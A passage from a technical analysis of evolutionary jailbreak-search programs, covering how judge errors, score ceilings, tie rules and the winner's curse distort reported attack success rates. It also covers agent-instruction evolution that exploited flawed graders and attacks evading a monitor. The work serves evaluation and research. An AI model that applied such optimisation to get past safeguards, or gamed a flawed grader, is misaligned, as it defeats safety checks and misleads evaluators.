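Partial credit helps if prompts that partly succeed tend to have offspring that fully succeed. But otherwise, selection fills the population with prompts that get the target to engage politely but reveal nothing.

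### Any success in *n* tries

Many evaluations give each attack several attempts and count it as successful if any attempt works. If the *n* attempts are independent and each works with probability *p*, the chance that the attack succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows how the score rises with the number of attempts under a perfect judge.

| True success probability *p* | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
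|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |

With 50 tries, a prompt that works one time in twenty scores 92% and one that works one time in ten scores 99.5%. Raising *p* from 0.10 to 0.50 adds only half a percentage point. In a two-way tournament between prompts with those two values of *p*, the better prompt's selection coefficient is 0.005, compared with 0.40 if the program tries each prompt once.

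For weak prompts, an any-success score can help. When two prompts have *p* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.10, the selection coefficient is 0.05 with one try, peaks at 0.26 with 13 tries and falls to 0.07 with 50. But if a program already has 50 responses per prompt, counting the successes works much better. The better prompt then wins about 83% of contests, a selection coefficient of 0.66. All these figures are calculated here and assume a perfect judge.

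False positives accumulate in the same way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate will wrongly pass 39.5% of requests if it scores 50 attempts at each. At a rate of 10%, a useless prompt scores 99.5%, the same as a prompt with *p* = 0.10 under a perfect judge.

They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no attack applied. With one answer per request, the ASR, here the share of requests with at least one answer judged a success, was 0% under all three of their judging methods. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% using a list of refusal phrases, 80% using a trained classifier and 50% using a language model with grading instructions. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put it at about 42%. Phrase matching therefore placed every request at the floor in the first case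 and at the ceiling in the second, so it could not have distinguished between requests in either.

### A flat archive in the MAP-Elites study

Mitra's June 2026 study has examples of a ceiling and what looks like a floor. It ran the same search against four models that are now old, so the results illustrate a mechanism but are weak evidence about current targets. Each run had 30 generations of 30 candidates, except for one target, which had 20 generations. The refusal-phrase judge gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply and 1 for compliance, though some results also include a score of 0.8.

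The search used six families of attack strategy. The table shows how many of them reached each score at their best.

| Target | 0.8 or above | 0.4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training | 6, all at 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Mitra says that Claude acknowledged the scenario and then changed direction without giving restricted content. No cell of the archive was meaningfully better than any other, so the search had no gradient to follow, and its best score stayed at 0.4 throughout. He adds that a larger budget might have changed this.

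A strict target is a plausible explanation, but the scoring scale could also be the cause. It has nothing between 0.4 and 0.8, so replies that differed in how much they gave away would have received the same score. A judge with a finer scale might have found a gradient in the same replies.

An archive that keeps the best score in each cell also works like an any-success score. If the 900 evaluations were spread evenly, each strategy family had 150 tries. Even if each try had only a 5% chance of drawing an ambiguous reply and the target otherwise refused, the family's best score would almost certainly have been 0.4 (calculated here). Mitra reports that all the attacks drew ambiguous replies, but the best scores alone can't confirm that. Either way, the program chose parents by their stored scores, which did not differ.

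The judge also adds some uncertainty. Mitra checked 50 responses by hand and found about 12% misclassified, mostly ambiguous replies scored as refusals. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 6% to 24%. He found no refusals scored as compliance, but a reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still be useless. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack method had an ASR of 96.0% under phrase matching but 2.7% under the language-model judge. On one target, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed only restated the request. The prompts in Mitra's study asked for an unspecified harmful thing, so some of Devstral's perfect scores may also have gone to replies with little harmful content.

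### Freezing and drifting on ties

How a flat archive behaves depends on its rule for ties. Mitra's program replaces a cell's occupant only if the newcomer scores strictly higher, which *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) gives as the standard MAP-Elites rule. When all scores are equal, such an archive fills its empty cells and then stops changing. In Mitra's runs, the number of filled cells levelled off around generation 20. Against the target that always scored 0.4, the last ten generations used 300 evaluations and can hardly have changed the archive.

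Each cell in a frozen archive holds whichever of the tied prompts reached it first, so the archive's contents are no more informative than the result of drift. The archive isn't drifting, though, because its contents no longer change.

Other archives accept ties. Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, study a version in which a newcomer replaces a cell's occupant if it scores at least as well. When all candidates score the same, every newcomer replaces the occupant, so the archive keeps changing at random. Suppose the archive has 36 cells, the number filled in Mitra's study, and each child of a randomly chosen parent lands in a random cell. All the cells' occupants will then descend from one founder after an average of 36 × 35 = 1,260 children (calculated here).

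Neither accepting nor rejecting ties is always better. Jansen and Wegener (2001), in *Evolutionary Algorithms*, compared two versions of a simple algorithm that keeps one parent and makes one child at a time. One version let a child replace a parent with the same score, and the other required a higher score. They constructed two problems, one favoring each version. On each problem, the favored version found the best solution in polynomial time, while the other needed exponential time, which is too slow to be practical on large problems.

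Accepting ties helps when the path to a better solution crosses a plateau, a region where all solutions score the same. *Theoretical Analyses of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms on Multimodal Objectives* (2020) explains that an algorithm accepting ties can cross the plateau by something like a random walk. In red-teaming, a prompt might need several changes that each leave its score the same before it starts to work. An archive that accepts ties can accumulate those changes, while one that rejects ties has to make them all in a single step from an existing prompt.

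Freezing also requires exact ties, and judge errors break them. Suppose a target never complies, 25 candidates compete for each of 36 cells, and the archive replaces an entry only when a new candidate scores strictly higher. A false positive with a perfect score fills its cell permanently because no later candidate can exceed that score. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about eight cells end up holding false successes, and with a rate of 10%, about 33 do (calculated here), so the archive would appear to show many weaknesses in a target that never complied.

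Programs that combine success with other measures can also break ties with those measures. AutoRISE adds diversity and novelty to its score, so if no attempt succeeds, it selects for those two alone, and its population keeps adapting but not towards better attacks.

### Judged successes on a strict target

When harmful responses are rare, even a fairly good judge produces mostly false successes. Suppose *p* is 0.01, the true-positive rate *a* is 0.9 and the false-positive rate *b* is 0.1. Out of 1,000 responses, 10 are harmful and the judge flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 108 judged successes are real, so the judge's precision is about 8%. In general,

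precision = *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*))

At *p* = 0.01, *b* has to fall to about 0.009 for half of the judged successes to be real. The table gives the precision for other values, with *a* = 0.9 throughout.

| *p* | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.01 | *b* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 8% | 47% |

Precision measured on a benchmark can therefore be very misleading. In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 and caught 97.4% of harmful responses. These figures and its *J* of 0.81 imply that nearly half of the responses were harmful. With the same error rates and *p* = 0.01, its precision would be about 6%, though it might be higher in practice if most of the harmless responses are plain refusals. Gao recommends correcting the ASR for the judge's precision, which is good advice if the precision was measured on responses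 like those in the run.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) found a floor caused by judge errors. The study sampled many completions of many variants of each harmful prompt. On the 20 hardest prompts, one of its judges, Granite, wrongly flagged about 1.4% of completions, and almost all the successes it reported were false. With *b* = 0.014 and *a* = 0.9, *p* must be above about 0.015 for most of the judged successes to be real (calculated here).

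The study also found that Granite's false-positive rate differed between prompts. If candidates in a red-teaming run differ in the same way, the search may do more than drift at the floor. When *p* is close to zero for every candidate, the judged success probability *q* consists almost entirely of false positives, so selection favours the prompts with the highest false-positive rates. This is the repeatable judge error described in the previous section, but here the candidates have almost no real differences that could outweigh it.

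### Searches that stop at the first success

*REPRO*, an evolutionary prompt optimiser from October 2026, reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on all 36 of its target models. This ASR is the share of tested harmful requests for which the judge accepted at least one response. The program starts with a population of 24 prompts and stops as soon as the judge accepts a response. It carries the best candidates forward with their original scores and never rescores them.

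Query logs survive for 211 behaviours on five targets. The median behaviour took 24 queries, which is the size of the starting population, so it needed no evolution. Most of these results therefore can't show whether selection works within a run. Selection did act between runs, because up to eight of the starting prompts usually came from a store of earlier successes. The hardest behaviour took 266 rounds and 5,589 queries.

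An ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, gives somewhat better evidence. It used 50 behaviours, a limit of 100 rounds and no stored successes.

| Version | ASR on GPT-4o-mini | ASR on Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 98% |
| Without analysis of failed attacks | 100% | 94% |
| Without combining several parents | 90% | 90% |
| With mutation strategies picked at random | 88% | 90% |
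| Without guaranteed survival for the best three | 90% | 94% |

Three of the four removals lowered the score on GPT-4o-mini by 10 to 12 points, but no single comparison with the full system was statistically significant, and none on that target could have been. Even if a version lost six behaviours and gained none, the test would give a *p*-value of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.0125 after correcting for four comparisons. A joint test found a difference among the five versions on GPT-4o-mini (*p* = 0.002) but not on Llama (*p* = 0.30). Each version ran only once, and the benefit of analysing failures remains unclear.

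The ablation also has a ceiling problem. All versions solved at least 88% of the behaviours, and their median successful search took three rounds or fewer, so there was little room for one to outperform another. No version ignored score when choosing parents, so the results don't show how much selection contributed.

The meaning of a 100% success rate depends on the judge. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an exact formula for the true success rate when a judge picks from *N* attempts: the chance that the judge accepts at least one, multiplied by its precision. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed (*p* = 0.01), and the judge accepts 90% of successes (*a* = 0.9) and 10% of failures (*b* = 0.1). With 24 attempts, the judge accepts a response 94% of the time, but the accepted response is a real success 8% of the time. A perfect judge would find a real success 21% of the time (calculated here).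 With unlimited attempts, the judged rate rises to 100% while the true rate stays at about 8%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the same limit for programs that keep sampling until a judge accepts.

REPRO's own judge is probably much better than this, but the evidence is contradictory. Two other models rescored 365 stored replies, and the paper concludes that its judge was stricter than either, but its table of labels shows the opposite. According to the table, GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237 replies that the judge had accepted (about 23%), and accepted only 6 of the 128 that it had rejected. The developers designed the sample to contain about 70% successes, which fits the table better than the text.

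Successes that take many attempts deserve more suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the longer a model fails at a mathematics problem before an automatic checker accepts its answer, the more likely it is that the acceptance is a mistake. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, the paper's formula implies that 23% of acceptances are false when the acceptance rate is one in 24. The figure rises to 49% at one in 50 and 100% at one in 100 (calculated here). In an evolutionary run, however, a late success could also mean that the prompts have improved.

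### Breeding only from judged successes

A strict target does help selection in one way, because when successes are rare, a real one is strong evidence that its prompt is better than the rest. Two-way tournaments waste most of this evidence because nearly all of their contests are ties between failures. A program that breeds only from judged successes uses all of it. RainbowPlus comes close, since it archives only prompts that score above 0.6.

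Under this rule, the selection gradient is *J*/*q̄* instead of *J*, where *q̄* is the average judged success probability. With a perfect judge and an average *p* of 0.01, selection is 100 times as strong as in two-way tournaments. But false positives raise *q̄*, which weakens selection, and at the floor they can easily make up most of *q̄*.

Suppose a tenth of a large population has *p* = 0.1 and the rest has *p* = 0, so the average *p* is 1%. The table shows the average *p* of the parents under each rule (calculated for this report).

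| Judge | Two-way tournaments | Only judged successes breed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.09% | 10.0% |
| *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.001 | 1.08% | 9.1% |
| *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.01 | 1.08% | 5.2% |
| *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.7% |

False positives hardly affect the tournaments, which achieve very little even without them. False positives remove most of the benefit of breeding only from successes, but that rule still outperforms the tournaments even with the worst judge in the table.

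Small populations gain less. With 30 candidates, three of which have *p* = 0.1, a perfect judge finds no successes in about 73% of generations, and the program needs some other way to choose parents. With *b* = 0.1, the judge accepts about three candidates per generation, of which on average only 0.27 really succeeded. If those three supply all the offspring, the effective population size falls to about three and drift is very fast.

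At the floor, *J* alone is therefore a poor guide to which judge to use. A cautious judge that catches only half of the harmful responses and flags 0.2% of the harmless ones has a *J* of about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the judge in the table's last row. Yet if only candidates judged successful breed, the parents selected by the cautious judge have an average *p* of 7.4%, compared with 1.7% for the other judge. However, in the population of 30, the cautious judge would accept a candidate in only about one generation in five.

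## Experiments in which noisy selection failed to accumulate gains

If scores are noisy and candidates are much alike, the scores reported by an evolutionary search should rise steadily while the candidates improve little or not at all. The best experimental tests of this come from a neighbouring field, evolving the instructions that guide AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands on a computer. A language model rewrites the agent's prompt, or a "skill" (a page of advice for a certain kind of work), while the agent's own model stays fixed. The program tries the agent with the new text and keeps the text if the score goes up. Evolutionary red-teaming uses the same loop with a different goal.

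In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested seven search methods with six models on four benchmarks, in 1,030 independent runs and more than 2.1 million test attempts. They hypothesize that these searches stall because noisy evaluation can't identify the improvements that language models propose.

### Noisy scores and divergent runs

When two runs of the same method report different scores, one run may have produced a better text, or the two texts may be equally good and one had a lucky evaluation. Zeng and colleagues separated these by repeating both steps. They ran each method at least eight times per model and benchmark, and evaluated each final text 8 or 16 times. The variance of a reported score is then

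σ² + τ²

where σ² is the evaluation noise and τ² is the variance in true quality between texts from separate runs. A population geneticist would recognise τ² as the variance between replicate populations with the same founders, which drift increases. Evaluating the final texts more often reduces the noise but leaves τ² unchanged.

The standard deviation of the evaluation noise ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. Both are large compared with the differences reported in the field. In 171 published comparisons, the new method led the strongest competing method by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the comparisons included an estimate of variance. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, detecting a lead that small would take about 23 runs per method. Comparisons between red-teaming methods that use one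 run per method may well have the same problem.

### Better candidates that selection missed

A search can also stall because it has no better candidates to select. To check for this, Zeng and colleagues had a language model write 100 skills based on ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tried each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. A randomly chosen skill succeeded 49.2% of the time. Choosing the best of the 100 for each task raised the estimated success rate to 61.8%.

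Much of that rise is a statistical artefact, because the best of 100 identical skills would also look better than average by chance. The researchers simulated this case and got 58.4%, so only the remaining 3.4 points are good evidence of real differences. That evidence depends on an assumption about how much skills can vary. Under the strictest version of that assumption they tried, the excess was 2.2 points and the uncertainty bands overlapped.

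They also point to one skill that reached 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above average, but luck alone could explain that margin. Each skill had 160 attempts in total, and the luckiest of 100 equally good skills would be expected to score roughly 7 to 10 points above average, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty (calculated here). The pool probably did contain better skills for particular tasks, but there is little evidence that any skill was better overall.

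A second pool of 100 skills was used to test whether the usual selection methods could find the better ones. Each selector was given one attempt per skill, or two if it followed an existing method's own rules. The remaining attempts provided an estimate of which skills were actually better. The seven methods included GEPA, which keeps a pool of prompts, and SkillOpt-Lite, which keeps a single skill and edits it.

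| How the program chooses between two skills | Chose the better one (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| At random | 50% |
| One attempt each, pass or fail | 49.7% ± 1.9 |
| Two attempts each, by SkillOpt-Lite's or GEPA's rules | 48.6% ± 2.6 |
| A judge scores each attempt separately | 45.4% ± 4.5 |
| A judge compares the two attempts | 49.0% ± 2.2 |
| A judge analyses the errors, then scores | 46.9% ± 3.5 |

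The judges read the agent's whole attempt but didn't learn whether it had passed. None of the selectors beat a coin toss.

In a two-way tournament with an errorless pass-or-fail test and one attempt each, the better candidate's chance of winning is 50% plus half the difference in success rates. An accuracy of at most 51.6%, the top of the interval, therefore means that two skills typically differed by about three percentage points or less on a given task (calculated here). The true differences may be somewhat larger, because the researchers had only 6 to 14 further attempts per skill to establish which was better. Any mistakes they made about this pull every figure in the table towards 50%.

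The result therefore doesn't separate selection from proposal as cleanly as the hypothesis does. The expected gain is *J* · Var(*p*), so the selectors may have failed mainly because the variance was small, in which case bolder proposals would have helped as much as better scoring. Population size also matters. An accuracy of 51.6% corresponds to a selection coefficient of about 0.03, which would outweigh drift in a well-mixed population of several hundred but is too small to help a program that keeps a single skill.

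### The winner's curse

Suppose 30 candidates are equally good and each gets one score with normally distributed noise. On average, the highest score overstates that candidate's true value by 2.04 standard deviations of the noise, although the candidate is no better than the rest. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

Suppose a red-teaming program measures each candidate's attack success rate (ASR), here the share of requests judged successful, on 40 freshly drawn requests. If every candidate's true rate is 50%, the noise has a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the best of 30 will appear to have a rate of about 66%. This overestimate grows with the number of candidates, to 2.51 standard deviations for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A program that stores its scores and plots the best so far will show a rising curve throughout the run, even if no candidate is better than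 the first.

When candidates do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the part that is not. For independent noise and a fresh test set, their result can be written as

overstatement = *I* · *σ*²(noise) / √(*σ*²(true) + *σ*²(noise))

where *I* is 2.04 for the best of 30. This is the counterpart of Miller and Goldberg's formula for the real gain, which has *σ*²(true) on top instead. If the true differences and the noise have the same standard deviation, half of the winner's lead over the average is real.

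Zeng and colleagues looked for this effect in actual runs. They took eight runs each of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA with each of two models, and re-evaluated all 119 versions of the evolved texts on the same 18 validation tasks, with eight attempts per task instead of one. By the runs' own scores, the texts had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. On re-evaluation, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

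Luck alone should produce a gap of about this size. Noise of about 4 points on Terminal-Bench's 53 test tasks implies noise of about 7 points on 18 tasks. The runs averaged about four versions each, and the best of four equally good versions should score about one standard deviation, or 7 points, too high (calculated here, assuming that individual tasks are equally noisy in both sets).

The runs also diverged in true quality. They all started from the same text, so the variance between them was zero at first, and by the last round it had reached 4.2 to 24.5 squared points (a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points). Average quality stayed flat or fell as the variance grew, which suggests that the runs were drifting rather than finding different improvements. Where the average fell, the rewriting was probably slightly harmful.

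In a further experiment, the researchers ran SkillOpt-Lite for up to eight rounds and reduced the noise by averaging 16 validation attempts per candidate instead of using one. The mean final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best text's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. They report no interval for the difference, but its direction supports the hypothesis. With single attempts, an ordinary skill would sometimes score 80% by luck. The search then stopped drifting but stayed stuck on that skill, because no later one could beat its score.

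Evolved pipelines show a similar drop in score when tests are repeated. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) evolved a population of 20 pipelines that combined small language models to write and repair code. Each generation, it scored every pipeline on 25 problems and chose parents in tournaments of three. The champion solved 106 of 164 problems in one full test but averaged 98.2 over five. Averaging lowered the scores of all the main pipelines by 5% to 7%, and McAndrews concludes that single evaluations select lucky candidates over good ones.

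The concern is reasonable, but the drop in scores doesn't demonstrate it, because three of the four pipelines compared were simple designs that the search had not selected, and their scores fell by about as much. Each pipeline's first result was also about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above its five-run average, which is unlikely to happen four times by chance. McAndrews may have followed up on configurations that had done well the first time, or something in the set-up may have changed between the tests.

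*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) has a better comparison, though a small one. It describes using both CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm for numerical problems, and plain random search to find reward functions. On fresh random seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower than before, on scores of up to about 0.7. The three random-search finalists scored higher than before, and their winner overtook the CMA-ES winner. The winner's curse explains why the CMA-ES scores fell but not why the random-search scores rose, so the new seeds may also have suited the random-search finalists better.

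### Large gains from flawed tests

Some papers on agent evolution report gains of 10 to 40 points, which are much too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on twelve benchmarks. They read the evolved texts, picked the one rule that seemed most responsible for each gain, and added only that rule to the original prompt. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, the single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

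In SpreadsheetBench, an agent fills in spreadsheets. The released grading program read formula cells without recalculating them, so it counted every formula as an empty cell. Telling GPT-5.4 nano to write values instead of formulas raised its score from 33.5% to 62.5%, and full evolution reached 64.6%. On a mathematics benchmark, some questions had an answer option stating that a stronger result than those in the other options could be proved. That option was correct all 85 times it appeared, and an evolved skill included an instruction to prefer it.

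A gain that one sentence can recover isn't necessarily spurious, because a single sentence can contain good advice. The researchers ran a better test by fixing the flawed evaluations and scoring the same texts again. The fixes included recalculating the formulas and grading answers on meaning instead of exact wording. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

Selection, not drift, produced these gains. Drift would have led independent runs to different results, but all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano arrived at the same rule, which was to write values instead of formulas. The rule was heritable, and the flawed grader rewarded it on so many tasks that its advantage was detectable even with noisy scores. The rewriting model, which had access to information about the failures, may have helped by proposing the rule often. The grader's flaw is a large-scale case of repeatable judge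 error, with a grading program in place of a judge.

The same rule was still worth about 6 points after the repair, because the recalculation software couldn't evaluate some functions. On 39 validation tasks, that is only two or three extra passes, about as much as the noise. Of 12 texts evolved under the repaired grader, half mentioned the rule but only two kept the behaviour. These runs used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the theory well. Runs reliably kept the behaviour when its advantage was far above the noise, and usually didn't when the advantage was close to the noise.

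Large real improvements survive noisy selection for the same reason. On HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several articles, GEPA kept a gain of 5.5 to 7.6 points after the repair because its prompts retrieved more of the right articles. In a simulated household, two methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent could see only the last two steps of its history, and changing that setting alone added 29 points in one run.

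### Loops that did improve

Hu and Tang ran loops in which a model rewrote its own instructions and checked the results on 600 held-out questions. They registered their predictions before running the main study. The final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when 16 questions guided selection, and by 1 to 5 points when 256 did.

The noisy loops did make progress on one task. When two models started from a one-sentence instruction for classifying questions, selection on only 16 questions improved their held-out accuracy by about 14 points. Selection on 256 questions improved it by 20 and 24 points.

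In a later test with a newer model, the first round of rewriting supplied 90% to 112% of the final gain, so the later rounds together added at most about a tenth of it and sometimes reduced it. This makes the experiment a less clear example of gains accumulating. Hu and Tang then started the loop from a competent instruction. With 16 questions, the loop's measured gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. A bad starting instruction allows a large improvement that almost any test can detect, but the differences that remain after that improvement are too small for the same test to detect.

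In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) gave small models a harmful instruction that the search could remove for a large gain. A loop that kept every apparent improvement generally found this one, but 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted brought no real benefit. When there was no large gain to find, it still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false improvements. Most accepted changes had to be false in that case, so the number accepted is more informative than the percentage that were false. Loops with a statistical test accepted fewer than one change per run. Each setting had three to five runs.

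*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports a related problem in agents that build up a written memory as they work. When the researchers shuffled the order of the tasks, an expected improvement of 1.5% became a loss of 4.5%. These agents don't compete in a population, so the result is more about unstable learning loops in general than about selection.

Program evolution is the best candidate for a real exception to Zeng and colleagues' hypothesis. When a computer can calculate a program's score without noise, there is no winner's curse. They cite steady gains in areas such as code for graphics processors, and leave open whether their hypothesis applies there.

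*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, which favours high-scoring parents, with a simple method that showed the model a random sample of earlier programs that had run successfully. On the same budget, the simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems with exact scores. Exact scores make the final gains real, but they don't establish that selecting high-scoring parents produced them. ShinkaEvolve did find the best solution on circle packing, where its developers had also found that selecting parents by score helped. It had only one run per problem.

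The results were worse with noisy scores. Gideoni and colleagues also searched for ways of organising calls to a model to answer competition mathematics questions. Designs from every search method scored more than 10 points lower on the test questions than on the validation questions, compared with a drop of about 5 points for a simple, unevolved majority vote. Harder test questions don't fully explain this, because the evolved designs also scored lower when the researchers re-evaluated them on the validation questions.

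### What carries over to red-teaming

The loops are very similar. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes a red-teaming agent that evolves its own attack skills and selects among them by attack success rate (ASR) on one benchmark, here the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds. Red-teaming scores are also noisy and depend on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and compared eight evaluators on identical outputs. Changing the evaluator or its cut-off could change the ASR and, in one comparison, which model appeared more robust.

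Results from agent skills may not apply to red-teaming, mainly because attack prompts may differ in effectiveness far more than skills do. A skill is a page of advice to a model that can already do much of the task, while one attack prompt may draw a refusal every time and another may work half the time. Larger differences are easier for selection to detect, but a red-teaming program often scores a prompt on a single response, which is much noisier than a score averaged over many tasks.

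These two differences have opposite effects, and the heritability of the scores shows their net effect. Hu and Tang took rewrites from loops guided by 256 questions, picked the best of each round on only 16 questions and scored it again on others. Between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate was real. In the earlier example of 30 red-teaming prompts, where *p* had a standard deviation of 0.1 and each prompt got one verdict, the figure was less than 3%, near the bottom of that range. If the standard deviation were 0.3, it would be about 24% (calculated here). Red-teaming therefore has an advantage only if its candidates really differ that much, which is most likely early in a run, when some prompts still draw refusals and others don't. Later, when the survivors all descend from a few successes, the search is more like a loop that starts from a competent instruction.

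The finding about flawed tests probably carries over more directly to red-teaming. Many of the flawed benchmarks graded answers with fixed rules, and evolution still exploited their weaknesses. Red-teaming judges have more weaknesses. In the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, human-rated harm did not clearly rise as the attacks went on.

Drift is less of a problem in red-teaming than in agent development. An agent developer needs the final text to be better than the original, whereas a red team can use any attack that works, including one found by luck. A run with useless selection can therefore still produce real failures, provided that someone verifies them. But it can't provide evidence that the surviving features made the attacks work, or that further generations would find stronger ones.

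Nobody seems to have tested directly whether noisy selection fails to accumulate gains in red-teaming. A literature search in December 2026 found no run whose developers had re-evaluated both the final prompts and their ancestors. Some developers, including Gautam and colleagues, retest their final attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a "reproducibility rate" for whether a failure recurs in independent trials. Such tests can show that an attack works, but not that it works better than its ancestors did. Nguyen and colleagues point out that several responses within one run are not repeated trials of the whole procedure, so they can't show how much independent runs would differ.

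The closest evidence is mixed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that several adaptive red-teaming steps worked no better than repeating the first step, but that optimisation with the evolutionary system AlphaEvolve raised the attack success rate from 20% to 26%. In that paper, an attack succeeded if it evaded a monitor and drew a harmful response.

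## Detecting a drift-dominated run from its lineage data

Any red-teaming program that tracks each prompt's parents can keep the records needed to re-evaluate the final prompts' ancestors. Those records can show whether a run was drift-dominated, meaning chance explains more of the change in true success than selection does. The tests below are roughly in order of strength.

### What to log

For every candidate, the program should save the full text, the parents, the operator that produced it, every score it received and the response each score was based on. It should also save the versions and sampling settings of the target, the judge and the rewriting model.

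Parent links are the most important part of the lineage data. Shelar and Desell used them, together with text similarity and existing labels, to sort ToxSearch-S's best prompts by the seed topic they came from. In one configuration, 34 of the 70 ungrouped prompts in the top score band belonged to the topic of a single seed. Without this sorting, the 70 prompts would have looked much more varied.

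An operator's name in the log can misrepresent how a candidate was produced. Ono, Harada and Miura (2026), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models*, traced the ancestry of their best results, whose lineages averaged about nine candidates. The language model sometimes returned a parent unchanged, and some crossovers drew the same parent twice, so they were really mutations. Ono and colleagues left the unchanged copies out of their operator counts. Such copies are worth keeping in a red-teaming log, because scoring a copy again re-evaluates its parent without extra work.

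Programs often delete discarded candidates, but an analyst needs them to check whether the survivors were better than the prompts they displaced. ToxSearch measures average fitness before removing any candidates, and Shelar and Desell explain that leaving out the under-performers would inflate the average and could hide a decline.

Model versions matter because commercial models can change during a run. ToxSearch-S calls its judge by a name that OpenAI can point at a newer version at any time. If that happens halfway through, the early and late scores are on different scales. Saving the responses partly solves this problem, since one fixed judge can rescore them all at the end. But rescoring can't remove the effect of random variation in the target's responses, because a prompt that scored well by chance is still judged on the same response.

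### Re-evaluating the surviving lineage

The most direct test is to trace the final prompts back to their seeds, then collect fresh responses to every ancestor and to a random sample of the ancestors' contemporaries that left no descendants. If the ancestors were better attacks than these contemporaries, selection was acting on real differences in attack quality.

In an invented run with 12 candidates, the program keeps four per generation, scores each on ten responses, and gives the top two scorers two offspring each. Afterwards an analyst collects 200 fresh responses from each candidate, and people label them.

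| Generation | Candidate | Parent | In-loop score | Re-evaluated success | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | seed | 0.5 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 0 | B | seed | 0.4 | 0.28 | 2 |
| 0 | C | seed | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0 | D | seed | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | E | A | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | F | A | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 1 | G | B | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | H | B | 0.4 | 0.28 | 2 |
| 2 | I | F | 0.6 | 0.31 | run ends |
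| 2 | J | F | 0.3 | 0.32 | run ends |
| 2 | K | H | 0.2 | 0.29 | run ends |
| 2 | L | H | 0.2 | 0.28 | run ends |

The winner, I, descends from F, which descends from A. In the loop, A, F and I scored 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. On re-evaluation they scored 0.30, 0.33 and 0.31, each with a standard error of about 0.03, so there is no sign that the line improved.

In the loop, the four parents averaged 0.45 and the four candidates without offspring averaged 0.15. On re-evaluation, the parents averaged 0.298 and the others 0.313. The 95% interval for the difference (parents minus others) runs from about −0.06 to +0.03, so the parents' apparent advantage of 0.30 was nearly all luck.

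If the original judge also scores the fresh responses, the analyst can separate luck from judge error. Suppose a line scored 0.8 in the loop, the same judge gives it 0.6 on fresh responses, and people find 30% of those responses harmful. Luck then accounts for 0.2 of the original score, and judge error accounts for 0.3.

A flat line with small enough errors rules out real improvement along that lineage from any cause. A rising line is harder to interpret, because good rewriting can raise it without selection. A better lineage can also win by chance, so the contemporaries matter and one lineage is rarely enough. The test also fails if the target has changed since the run. It needs many responses, too. Telling a prompt with *p* = 0.3 from one with *p* = 0.4 with 80% power takes about 350 responses from each (calculated here).

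Programs that keep a single champion are especially prone to false progress, because each new champion had to score higher than the one it replaced. Hu and Tang give an example in which a change lowers the true score by one standard deviation of the noise. When such a change is accepted, its measured effect overstates its true effect by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, so it looks like a gain of about half a standard deviation. A lineage of accepted changes can therefore appear to improve at every step while getting worse.

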